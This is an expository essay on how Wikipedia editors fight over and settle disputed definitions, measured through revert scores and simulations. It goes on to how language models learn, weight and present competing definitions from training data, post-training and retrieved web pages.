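In October 2010, two Wikipedia editors argued over the first sentence of the article "Climate change denial". One had written that the term describes "those said to be downplaying" global warming. The other restored an earlier wording, "attempts to downplay". On the talk page, the first editor objected that this wording made a claim about people's motives without making clear who was claiming it. The second replied that the next sentence already made that clear. In effect, they disagreed about whether the definition reported how people use the term or took a side.

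De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, use the exchange to show that editors argue both on the talk page and in the short summaries they attach to their edits. Neither is part of the article, so someone who looked up the term that day would have found one wording or the other, depending on the hour, but not the reasons for either.

A language model that learns only from the articles is in the same position as that reader. What it can learn about a disputed definition depends on whether the text records the dispute or only its outcome. For example, the lead of "Consciousness" mentions the lack of consensus, but the lead of "AI alignment" mentions no disagreement.

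### Measuring an edit war

In January 2010 the English Wikipedia had 3.2 million articles, too many for researchers to read every argument. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, therefore looked for edit wars with a program that compared all the versions of an article. If two versions were identical, the editor who saved the later one had reverted everything in between.

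Reverts alone are a poor sign of a dispute, because editors also use them to remove vandalism. The team therefore counted only mutual reverts, in which each of two editors has reverted the other, and combined them into a score called M:

M = E × Σ_{(N_d, N_r) < max} min(N_d, N_r)

N_d is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, and N_r is the number the reverting editor has made. Each pair of editors has a value equal to the smaller of these two numbers. M is the sum of these values, excluding the largest, multiplied by E, the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts.

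Weighting each pair by its less experienced editor keeps vandals from raising the score much. Experienced editors usually get a vandal banned after a few edits, so a pair that includes a vandal adds only a few points, even if the other editor has made thousands of edits. Two people who have each made hundreds of edits are more likely to be arguing about the content. The researchers left out the largest pair so that a private feud between two people would not make an article look controversial. They multiplied by E so that wars involving more people would score higher.

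Suppose Maya has made 200 edits to an article, Omar 150, Priya 100, and Vic, a vandal, 2. Maya has exchanged reverts with each of the others, and Omar and Priya have exchanged reverts with each other. The pairs are worth 150 (Maya and Omar), 100 (Maya and Priya), 100 (Omar and Priya) and 2 (Maya and Vic). Dropping the largest pair leaves a total of 202, and multiplying by four editors gives M = 808. Without Priya, dropping the largest pair would leave only the 2 from Maya and Vic, and M would be 3 × 2 = 6.

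The researchers compared scores with the judgments of human readers, then counted an article as controversial if M was above 1,000. A later paper by some of the same people describes E as the total number of editors involved in the article. That would give much higher scores, so published values of M are not always comparable.

M can also rise after a dispute has ended, as *The dynamic nature of conflict in Wikipedia* (Gandica, Sampaio dos Aidos and Carvalho, 2018) points out. Suppose Maya, Omar and Priya settle their dispute, and each then makes 50 more edits without reverting anyone. Their pairs are now worth 200, 150 and 150, so M rises to 4 × 302 = 1,208, and the article becomes "controversial" after the controversy has ended. The paper proposes a score, C, that counts how many times the members of each pair have reverted each other, so it stays constant once the reverts stop. The two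 scores have 80 of their 100 most controversial articles in common, but C is better at showing when a dispute ended.

### One war, several wars, or war without end

Yasseri and colleagues traced M over the life of each controversial article and found three patterns. In the most hopeful one, a single edit war is followed by consensus. M climbs faster and faster, then levels off, as it did for the article on the Muhammad cartoons that the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published.

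Other articles, such as "Iran", alternate between edit wars and calm. News can restart a war, but so can new editors who dislike the wording earlier editors agreed on. The researchers examined 44 articles about solid concepts and facts, which news was unlikely to affect, and found that an average of about 1,300 edits separated one war from the next. Editors can therefore dispute a settled definition again even if nothing has happened to the thing it defines.

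In the third pattern, editors never reach even a temporary consensus, and M keeps rising, as it did for "Anarchism" and "Barack Obama". These endless wars are very rare. About 12,000 articles, less than 1% of the total, scored above 1,000, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. Nearly all the highest-scoring articles were in endless wars. Some with lower scores were too, so the total number of endless wars is higher than 100.

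Some of these wars may also not be as endless as they look. Gandica and colleagues use the article "Anarchism" to show M rising during periods when C stays flat. At least part of M's steady rise there seems to come from former opponents who went on editing peacefully.

A few editors do most of the fighting. In many articles, the five pairs of editors with the most mutual reverts accounted for more than half of M over long periods. The main exceptions were the endless wars, in which newcomers kept replacing the editors who left. The wording of a disputed definition can therefore depend on which few editors cared enough to fight over it.

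The researchers call it consensus when M levels off, but this shows only that editors have stopped reverting one another. The team read the talk pages and found that debates rarely ended on their merits. More often, they ended because someone intervened from outside, the participants became exhausted, or one group clearly outnumbered the other. This was an impression, not a count, but it is a good reason not to assume that the surviving definition had the best arguments.

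### Simulating how editors agree

Why would people who disagree stop fighting, and why would they start again? Iñiguez, Török and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment*, tried to answer this with a simulation. They gave each imaginary editor an opinion between 0 and 1, and the article a position on the same scale. The editors then repeatedly do two things:

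1. They talk in pairs. If two editors' opinions are close enough, both move towards the middle. Otherwise they ignore each other.
2. They read the article. An editor whose opinion differs from it by more than a set tolerance edits it, which moves it part of the way towards that opinion. An editor who can tolerate the article leaves it alone and moves a little closer to it.

An edit changes the article's position from A to A + μ(x − A), where x is the editor's opinion and μ is the fraction of the gap that one edit closes. Suppose the article is at 0.5, the tolerance is 0.2 and μ is 0.1. An editor at 0.9 moves the article to 0.54, while an editor at 0.6 leaves the article alone and their own opinion shifts to 0.59.

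Editors with little tolerance for each other would split into groups that never agree if they could only talk. But even editors who ignore one another read and edit the same article, so they always reach agreement eventually if nobody joins or leaves, though this can take an extremely long time.

The agreement need not be a fair compromise. If each edit changes the article very little, the article stays near the middle while editors at the extremes keep contesting it. With somewhat larger edits, it swings between the camps and then quickly settles, more often near one extreme than in the centre. With very large edits, the extreme editors soon adopt the majority view. In a later review, *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, Yasseri (2025) warns that the article everyone finally agrees on may not represent the range of opinions among its editors, "let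 alone the objective truth".

The simulation produces endless wars only when new editors replace old ones. In one set of runs, editors were mostly at peace when the chance of a replacement at each step was 1 in 1,000, and mostly at war when it was 3 in 1,000. A newcomer at one extreme does little harm, because a few edits satisfy him. But if newcomers arrive at both extremes, each side undoes the edits that satisfied the other, and more newcomers may arrive before the first ones have settled down.

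Iñiguez and colleagues reproduced all three patterns found on Wikipedia, along with the typical lengths of the peaceful periods, by adjusting the tolerance and the rate of replacement. Because they chose these settings to fit, the result shows only that turnover among editors could explain the patterns. Gandica and colleagues produced low, medium and high levels of conflict with a rather different simulation, mainly by making the editors less tolerant.

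Simulations also let researchers test policies. Locking an article against newcomers makes peace more likely, which fits what Wikipedia's administrators already do, but it also preserves whatever wording was in place. Banning editors with extreme opinions delayed agreement. According to Yasseri, such editors disturb a deadlocked article enough for it to settle, though not necessarily on the truth or on a democratic compromise.

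The simulation's biggest weakness for disputed definitions is that it represents a whole article as a single number. An article at 0.5 might describe both definitions fairly, or it might blend them into a vague one that nobody uses. The simulation treats these articles as the same, although a reader would learn about the dispute only from the first. The senses of "consciousness" also don't lie on a line between two extremes. Iñiguez and colleagues acknowledge that many topics have several dimensions, and say they deliberately chose the simplest case.

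### Mediation and requests for comment

Real editors who can't agree on the talk page can also ask a volunteer mediator for help or open a request for comment, which invites the wider community to join the discussion.

De Kock and Vlachos wanted to know which disputes go to mediation. They found 7,425 talk-page disputes by looking for the tags editors put on articles whose accuracy or neutrality they question, and 201 others that had gone to a mediator. Of the 386 mediations on record with a clear result, 237 succeeded and 149 failed. More than 2,000 others received only a "general closure", often because the editors had not discussed the dispute enough beforehand.

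De Kock and Vlachos compared disputes of the same length and found that editors hedged more in those that stayed out of mediation and used "you" and "I" more in those that went to it. They suggest that hedging signals a willingness to compromise. Their best program for predicting mediation scored 0.40 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.12 and a perfect score is 1. It did better when given the edit summaries as well as the talk page, which supports the idea that editors carry on one argument in both places.

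A dispute can stay out of mediation without ending well, because editors may give up or not know that mediation exists. The researchers judged for themselves whether 35 of the disputes were constructive, and they agreed with the label in 25 cases. They did not examine what happened to the article afterwards, so a dispute could count as constructive even if one side's definition disappeared from it.

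Requests for comment have a clearer ending, at least in principle. Any experienced editor who took no part in the discussion can close one with a written summary of the outcome. After 30 days, a bot removes the notice even if nobody has closed the request. Jane Im and colleagues studied about 7,000 requests from 2011 to 2017, according to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*. Neutral editors formally closed about 57%. Another 10% or so ended informally because the participants overwhelmingly agreed. About a third went stale without a resolution. Im (2018) published all 7,316 requests in *rfc.sql*.

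The team also interviewed ten editors who often close requests. Requests failed mainly because the opening statement was unclear or biased, the quarrel was so long that nobody wanted to read it, or the topic was too obscure to interest outsiders. A dispute about a technical definition could easily have all these problems. Vice's *A Third of Wikipedia Discussions Are Stuck in Forever Beefs*, for instance, mentions a long-running edit war over the meaning of "neuroticism".

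When a request goes stale, the article still has to contain some definition. Steinsson (2023), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, explains that editors normally restore the earlier wording and keep it until there is a consensus for change. This stops articles from switching back and forth every day, but it favours whichever definition was there first. The article may then state the old definition as confidently as before, although nobody has shown that it is better than the proposed one.

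### When editors disagree about politics

People who disagree might write a better article together than people who agree. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), using more than 230,000 articles about politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much text they had added to articles on American conservatism and American liberalism, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). They considered an article's team polarized if its members' scores varied widely.

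These estimates are rough. The researchers sent a survey to 500 editors, and 118 replied. Among the 28 whose answers they could use for the comparison, the correlation between estimated politics and stated party was only 0.35.

A program built by Wikimedia's researchers rated the quality of each article on six levels, from a bare stub to a featured article. It matches the rating that human editors gave about 63% of the time and is within one level about 91% of the time. Polarized teams had better articles, even after Shi and colleagues allowed for the article's length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. One extra unit of polarization multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 18.57 for political articles, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. (The paper's table gives slightly different figures for politics and science.)

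The large figure for politics corresponds to a full unit of polarization, which is a very large difference. Polarization is the variance of the scores, so a team would have to be split evenly between −1 and +1 to reach a full unit. The variance across all editors of political articles was 0.04. If the regression used the same scale, as the definition suggests, a difference of 0.04 would multiply the odds by 18.57^0.04, or about 1.12, for political articles, and by about 1.03 for the other two groups. The benefit therefore looks modest at ordinary levels of disagreement.

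The talk pages suggest how disagreement might help. The most polarized third of teams discussed a range of subjects 5.6% narrower than the least polarized third did, but used a vocabulary 23.4% more varied. Polarized teams also had longer discussions with fewer hostile comments, and cited Wikipedia's rules more often.

De Kock and Vlachos found that the abbreviation "WP", which editors use when they cite a rule, was more common in disputes that went to mediation. "NPOV", for neutral point of view, was much more common in disputes that didn't, but that may be largely because the researchers had found those disputes partly by looking for neutrality tags. Citing a rule can probably focus an argument or inflame it, depending on who does it and why.

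One editor surveyed by Shi and colleagues recalled a dispute over the meaning of "refugee" that the editors settled with "legal arguments that would convince an impartial observer". This worked because refugee law has definitions that both sides could look up. Editors arguing about "consciousness" have nothing comparable to consult.

Other respondents said that without a balance of opinion, when a lone editor opposed a like-minded group, the conflict was more bitter and often ended with someone banned.

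The study cannot show that political disagreement caused the better articles, because editors chose where to work, and people who are willing to cooperate with their opponents may already be better editors. A high rating also does not mean that an article describes a dispute fairly. Editors consider neutrality, among other things, when they choose featured articles, but a single score cannot show whether an article explains both sides' definitions or explains only one of them very well.

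### From the argument to the wording

Only Steinsson looks closely at how the text of articles changed. He used a fixed scheme to classify how 63 articles treated fringe views, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, at different points in their history. Early versions often lent these views credence or gave them false balance. Later versions increasingly rejected them, although the neutrality rule was supposed to apply to early and later versions alike.

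According to Steinsson, the change came from how editors interpreted the rule. Editors who opposed fringe views won some important early disputes. Their opponents became discouraged and left, or were removed by administrators, which made the next disputes easier for the remaining editors to win. In the simulations, newcomers break a consensus by bringing back opinions that had disappeared. Steinsson's history shows that departures can also create a lasting consensus by removing one of the opinions.

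For pseudoscience, this outcome is mostly what due weight requires. But the same process could occur when both sides have a good case. If the editors who think of consciousness as subjective experience lost a few early arguments and left, the article might end up defining consciousness as awareness even though no one had shown that definition to be better. Steinsson studied topics on which reliable sources mostly agree, so his results do not show how often this happens with disputed definitions.

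*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) gives a more optimistic summary of earlier research. Articles tend to become more moderate in tone as people edit them, because slanted articles attract editors with opposing views, the most biased contributors drop out, and the rest restrain themselves. The arrival of opponents should help both sides of a dispute survive in the text, but the departure of the most biased contributors could remove one side, so an article with a moderate tone may or may not represent both. The paper also warns against judging an edit in isolation, since articles often change quickly.

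Disputes can also be identified by tracking changes to an article's sources. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which at least two editors repeatedly added and removed the same scientific publication, with at least three such changes within seven days. They found 2,221 such cases, involving 3,514 publications, in English articles created since 2018. They checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found that 88 were genuine disputes.

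These disputes were more frequent in the social sciences and humanities. Yang and colleagues note that topics in these fields often involve social values and leave more room for interpretation. Editors were also more likely to fight over publications that are free to read, perhaps because more of them could check what the publications say. A definition becomes hard to defend under the rule of due weight if an editor removes its main source. However, the study identifies which publications editors fought over, but not what the articles said after the disputes ended.

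It is hard to match an argument to the edit that resulted from it. *There is No Deadline* (Kaltenbrunner and Laniado, 2012) identified days of unusually heavy discussion on talk pages and days of unusually heavy editing. Only about 12% of the discussion peaks fell on the same day as an editing peak, and about a third fell within two days of one. Editors may argue for weeks and then change a single sentence, or an administrator may lock the article so that editors can only discuss it, as happened with "Barack Obama" in March 2009.

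Two years earlier, the editors of that article had held a poll on which of 13 supposed controversies about Obama to include. Readers can see which controversies or definitions an article includes, but only the talk page shows which ones the editors considered and left out.

Counting reverts cannot fill this gap, because two articles could have the same M and the same C but end up with different text. Suppose the editors of two articles on intelligence fought equally hard and stopped at the same time. One article now opens with "Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, though some researchers define it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently." The other opens with only "Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals."

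None of these studies compares leads before and after a large number of disputes to see which definitions survived, so nobody knows what share of disputed definitions on Wikipedia appear as disputed. Someone could find out by taking articles in which the reverts had stopped, listing the definitions each side had wanted, and checking whether the lead still contains them and says who uses them. C would help to identify when the reverts had stopped, and human readers could classify the wording as Steinsson did.

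Much also depends on which copy of Wikipedia a developer uses. Yasseri and Kertész (2012, *Value production in a collaborative environment*) explain that people can download either the full history of the articles or only their latest versions. A copy of the latest versions contains whatever wording was in place when someone made it. Two such copies made a few hours apart in October 2010 would have contained different definitions in the article "Climate change denial". The full history would include both, but most of the editors' reasons would still be on the talk page. Talk pages would not always help either, because editors in some languages hardly use them for arguments. Yasseri and colleagues found that editors on the Hungarian Wikipedia mostly just reverted each other.

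## What models learn from sources that define a word differently

The copy of Wikipedia that a developer downloads usually has one wording of each definition, but a language model also learns from textbooks, news reports, forums and research papers that define the same word differently. The model can therefore still learn a definition that lost an edit war on Wikipedia. A chatbot that searches the web before answering can also find that definition in the pages it reads.

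### Learning the mix of definitions

Suppose that 70% of the passages defining "consciousness" in the training text say it is awareness, 20% say it is subjective experience and 10% say it is wakefulness. Suppose also that nothing earlier in the passages shows which definition is coming. Training penalises the model according to how improbable it found the definition that actually came next. The average penalty is:

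L = −Σ q · log₂ p

Here q is the share of passages that give a definition, and p is the probability the model assigns to it. L is smallest when p equals q for every definition. A model that matches the mix has an average penalty of 1.16 bits. A model that gives awareness 98% and the other two 1% each has a lower penalty on most passages but a much higher one on the rest, so its average is 2.01 bits. Prediction training therefore rewards a model for assigning minority definitions probabilities that match how often they appear.

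What users see also depends on how the chatbot chooses from these probabilities.

| How the chatbot chooses | Awareness | Subjective experience | Wakefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the probabilities | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Always the likeliest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If 70% of sources define consciousness one way, 20% define it as subjective experience and 10% define it a third way, a model that matches its sources will give the definitions in those proportions. Squaring the proportions and rescaling them to add up to 100% raises the most common definition to about 91% of answers and cuts subjective experience to about one answer in 14. Developers can adjust probabilities in this way with a setting called temperature. Chatbots apply it to each token rather than to whole definitions, so the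 real figures would differ, but lower temperatures generally favour the most common definition.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether small models keep contradictory answers in proportion to their share of the training text. He trained models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the probability, counting every error that could have occurred. In a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), that share was 59% when the errors were random. It fell to about 49% when the wrong solutions all followed the same false rule, almost exactly matching the correct solutions' 50% share of the text.

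Competing definitions are more like the consistent rule than like random errors, because people who use "conscious" to mean "awake" do so consistently, so prediction training probably does little to remove them. But these models were tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov found one consistent false rule that they did come to favour less, though he could not explain why. The comparison with maths is also imperfect, because a maths problem has a right answer, whereas several definitions of a word can accurately describe how people use it.

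Krestnikov also warns against comparing answers one pair at a time. Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct and take the same form, while the other half are split evenly among ten different errors. A model that matches the text gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution wins every comparison, even though the model is as likely to give an error as the correct solution. In the same way, a stock phrase could beat a more common idea that is worded in several ways. Suppose 40% of passages define consciousness with the same sentence about awareness, while 60% describe subjective experience in six different ways, each with a 10% share. A model that always gave the likeliest sentence would define consciousness as awareness, although most of its sources meant experience. An encyclopedia's first sentence could easily become the stock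 phrase because so many websites copy it.

### How much of the training text is Wikipedia

Developers also change the mix by repeating some sources. Amazon repeated Wikipedia ten times to train its model *AlexaTM 20B* (2022), so that Wikipedia made up 9% of the training text. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens and calls it common practice to repeat text that is rich in knowledge. One of the mixes its developers tested included Wikipedia twice.

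*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for a large collection of openly licensed text. Wikipedia and its sister sites, such as Wiktionary, made up about 3% of the collection after filtering. The researchers used this text six times in the main part of training, which raised its share to 8.6%. The same text made up 15.3% of a short final phase that used only their best sources. These shares may be higher than usual, because the collection leaves out most of the web for copyright reasons.

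Repeating a document in the training data can greatly increase its share of the definitions of a single word. If 20 documents define a word and one of them is its Wikipedia article, the article supplies 5% of the definitions. If the developer includes that article six times and the others once, its share rises to 6 out of 25, or 24%.

The Common Pile includes talk pages, but only the latest version of each page. A model trained on it can learn from some of the arguments about a definition, but the older wordings appear only where editors quoted them. The researchers also removed very short documents, which may have included talk pages with only a comment or two.

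Other developers treat Wikipedia differently or don't say what they do. The training text for *OPEN-1B* (2026) has no separate Wikipedia source, and the model saw no document twice. Wikipedia articles could be among the web pages that make up most of the text, however. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) groups encyclopedias with news and articles in a category of minor sources, so readers can't work out the share that comes from encyclopedias. Even an exact share would probably understate Wikipedia's influence on definitions, because most web pages don't define anything.

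### Whether a model learns which sources to rely on

A model might also learn for itself that some sources are more useful than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Wikipedia and the message board 4chan. Knowing what a Wikipedia article contains probably helps a model predict more of its other training text than knowing what a 4chan post contains.

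To test the idea, they took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the people's names with random aliases. A definition looked something like "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz is Cleopatra. The first string was a tag that stood for the source. Other documents contained questions and answers about xyz, such as what xyz did (queen). The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained Pythia, an existing model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and questions together. One tag was reliable, so if it introduced xyz as Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. The other was unreliable, so if it introduced abc as Socrates, the answers about abc were false of Socrates.
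2. They trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. This stage had no questions, so only the tags hinted at which definitions to rely on.
3. They asked the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases introduced with the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it made less use of those with the unreliable tag. The tags were random strings, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 sets of them, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked the model directly who xyz was.

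They also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other only 5%, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more strongly than true definitions with the unreliable one. If an encyclopedia's style works like such a tag, a poor definition in an encyclopedia could influence a model more than a good one on a forum.

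The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. The researchers don't fully know what causes it, but they suspect that the first stage changes what each later training step does. They found that after the first stage, a training step that made a reliable-tag definition more probable was also more likely to make the right answers about that alias more probable. They could not show that this pattern caused the effect.

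When asked directly who an alias was, the model did better with a third tag, which it had never seen before the second stage, than with the reliable one. The researchers could not explain this result, which disappeared when they combined the two training stages. The model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag. If so, the experiment is better evidence that models learn to discount unreliable sources than that they learn to favour reliable ones.

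The experiment makes it plausible that a model gives extra weight to encyclopedic style, but does not show that any model does. It used toy data in which each alias stood for one person, so every definition was either right or wrong. With a disputed word, a source would count as reliable in this sense if other texts used the word the same way. A model could therefore learn to rely on encyclopedias because they follow majority usage, even though that would not make them fair to the minority who use the word differently.

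Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested real styles, though not encyclopedias, in *Formality is Favored*. They invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them, so that one person might be born in Nanjing in a newspaper-style text and in Paris in a novel-style one. After training on both, Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the newspaper version in 64% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. It favored newspapers over social media in 61% of comparisons and showed no clear preference between newspapers and scientific reports.

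These preferences were modest, and the researchers could change them. The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when other texts supported both sources' claims equally often, and it reversed when nine texts supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers. This supports the idea that models favour formal writing because it usually agrees with the rest of their training text. Models could therefore favour a widely repeated definition both because it is frequent and because its repetition leads them to favour the style of the sources that use it.

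Later evidence gives less support to the idea that a source's reputation matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 made-up documents supporting a false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Rewriting the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all made no difference. Famous names might have been expected to help, because *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) had interpreted the reliable-tag result as a model inferring how reliable a source is. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the false belief somewhat, but it mattered more that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

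This does not refute the earlier experiments. All the made-up documents supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between them, and a famous name that appears once in the training text has no track record there for the model to learn from. But it does suggest that 40,000 pages repeating a definition would influence a model more than a respected institution's name on a few of them.

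Developers could label sources to make them easier to distinguish. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting a web address such as en.wikipedia.org before each document, which helped models learn more from the same amount of text. The models may have learned to prioritize useful sources, or only to group similar documents. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model trained with detailed labels needed 60 billion tokens to reach results that otherwise took 100 billion, but that coarse labels made no noticeable difference.

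Labels might help a model learn that hospitals use "conscious" differently from philosophers, but they might also make it harder for the model to tell which meaning is intended in a short prompt like "What is consciousness?" *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that models trained with labels did better on long prompts but were worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text it was.

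### From varied answers to one longer answer

Post-training changes the mix again. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the original text predictor Llama 2 with the chat version Meta made from it. They collected five answers from each model to each of 50 open-ended questions and 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

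The similarity score for two answers was the number of distinct words in both divided by the number in at least one, with forms such as "aware" and "awareness" counted as the same word. On the controversial questions, the average score rose from 0.17 for the text predictor to 0.36 for the chat version. This rise may reflect length rather than a loss of variety, because the chat version's answers were about eleven times as long, and long answers tend to share more words even when they make different points.

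The researchers then had GPT-4 classify each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The text predictor mostly chose one side, and its choice varied from sample to sample. The chat version usually presented both sides, and it was consistent across samples. When an answer from the text predictor contained information that the chat version left out, GPT-4 generally rated that answer unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training had mostly removed poor answers and combined the good ones. In the terms used by Sorensen and colleagues, the model had become less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic.

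Other researchers had found that outputs did narrow. Robert Kirk and colleagues, for instance, reported that training on human preferences made a model's outputs less varied, particularly when it summarised texts. The two findings are compatible, because an answer that covers two definitions can still leave out a third, and researchers cannot detect that omission with questions that have only two sides. Suppose the chat version always gives awareness and subjective experience together as the two meanings of "consciousness". Each user then learns two definitions, where the text predictor would usually have given one, but nobody learns that the word can also mean wakefulness.

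Training on raters' preferences can greatly change how often a model gives each kind of answer. In its ideal form, one common method multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a text predictor lists several definitions in only 1% of its answers. If those lists score highly enough to have their probability multiplied by 200, and the other answers' probabilities stay the same before rescaling, lists will make up 2/(2 + 0.99), or about 67%, of answers. If raters instead prefer the familiar definition on its own, the same method will make that answer even more common.

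Lake and colleagues also got very similar answers from the text predictor without further training, by showing it suitable examples and giving it hints about the content. So the original model already had the information in the longer answers, and post-training mainly changed how often it appeared. These experiments used models from 2023, and developers have changed their methods since, so researchers would need to measure separately how many definitions current models list.

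### When two web pages disagree

A chatbot that searches the web has the text of several pages in its input when it writes an answer, so it can use a definition that editors changed that morning, even though its training text may be many months old. But the search engine selects those pages, and the chatbot has to handle any conflicts between them.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how models choose between conflicting passages, using questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They used Google to find passages supporting each answer, then gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no". They told it to answer "yes" or "no" using only these passages. A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported. They showed each pair in both orders so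 that position would not affect the result.

For Llama 2 and three of the other models, a passage's win rate depended mainly on how closely it matched the question. This was much less true of GPT-4. Adding a first sentence stating that the text was about the question made a passage win substantially more often. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone had little effect or made it win less often.

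If this applies to definitions, a model could favor a page that opens with "What is consciousness?" over a better page that begins with a patient in a coma. An encyclopedia entry would benefit from naming and defining the word at once, but not from its footnotes. Li and colleagues found a preference for formal styles, but they studied what a model learns in training, whereas Wan and colleagues studied how it uses text it has just been given. A model could do these differently, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

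Wan and colleagues also withheld the web addresses, so the models could not recognise a trusted site by name. They required a yes or no, while a chatbot answering a real user could report that the pages disagree. Models from 2023 are poor evidence of what current ones do, but later studies have found that models still have trouble judging sources.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one with different answers, and none consistently relied on the trustworthy one. The order of the sources swayed some models. Llama models favoured the first source by a wide margin, and GPT-4o often favoured the last. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) also found that a model's stated confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable its evidence was.

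In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models from the Gemma and Qwen families answered multiple-choice questions after reading which answer a predictor had chosen and how often it was right. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its choice should make no difference. If it is right 0% of the time, its choice should be ruled out. Both models still moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases, and moved further when its stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. Warning a model that a source is unreliable may therefore do little to stop it from repeating that source's definition.

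Asking a model to judge its sources first may not help much either. *ConflictScore* (2026) describes a small trial in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b assessed how trustworthy its sources were before rewriting its answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

These tests assume that one source deserves more trust than the other. A nursing textbook and an encyclopedia of philosophy could both be right about how their readers use "conscious", so a chatbot that finds both does not need to decide which to believe. It can usually tell the user where each definition comes from, because it has the sources' titles and web addresses, which a model rarely has for definitions it learned in training.

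## How many definitions and viewpoints current models offer

A chatbot could name the source of its definition without offering any others. Researchers can count the views a model offers in a single answer, across many answers to the same question, or after a user asks for more, and these counts can differ greatly. Most of the research counts opinions, examples or factual claims, so it provides only indirect evidence about definitions.

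### How many views one answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether a model's answer represented them. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Fifteen of their 60 questions were political, such as whether the government should impose stricter gun control. The other 45 covered subjects such as religion, family and work, and included "Is there life after death?" Each participant took three questions, and did three things for each:

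1. They wrote a short answer of their own.
2. They read answers from eight models and rated how well each one represented their view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted on whether they agreed with at least ten other participants' answers.

A program then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that group rated its answer at least 4 on average. The model's score for a question was the share of viewpoints it covered.

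The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 (Google's Gemma 3) to 0.42 (DeepSeek V3) out of 1. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.17, so a typical answer covered more than one viewpoint but fewer than half of them. Together, the eight models scored 0.69, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of them covered it.

When larger groups count for more, the average score rises to 0.48 but looks worse, because a model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than that.

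This test is demanding. On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, including the wish for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants shared. The other seven models covered none. They probably did mention that many people want stricter laws, but too briefly or too coolly for those people to feel represented. A definition needs less. For someone who uses "conscious" to mean "awake", one accurate sentence about her usage may be enough, even if the answer doesn't take her side.

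The scores also depend on how many groups the program divides people into. About 60 participants answered each question, and on free speech the program split them into 16 groups, averaging about four people each. The models covered between two and eight of these groups. Many of the viewpoints overlap, since across all the questions people agreed with 49% of the statements they saw from other groups. Wu and Bodhwani add that a test can measure coverage only of the views its collection method finds. This test collected the views of English-speaking Americans.

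How well a model did depended on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, but on the other 45, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. A model that describes the dispute over "racism" well may therefore do badly with "intelligence". Neutrality is also a poor substitute for coverage. Among seven of the models, those with higher coverage tended to be the ones that readers in an earlier study found more politically slanted, although seven is too few to show much.

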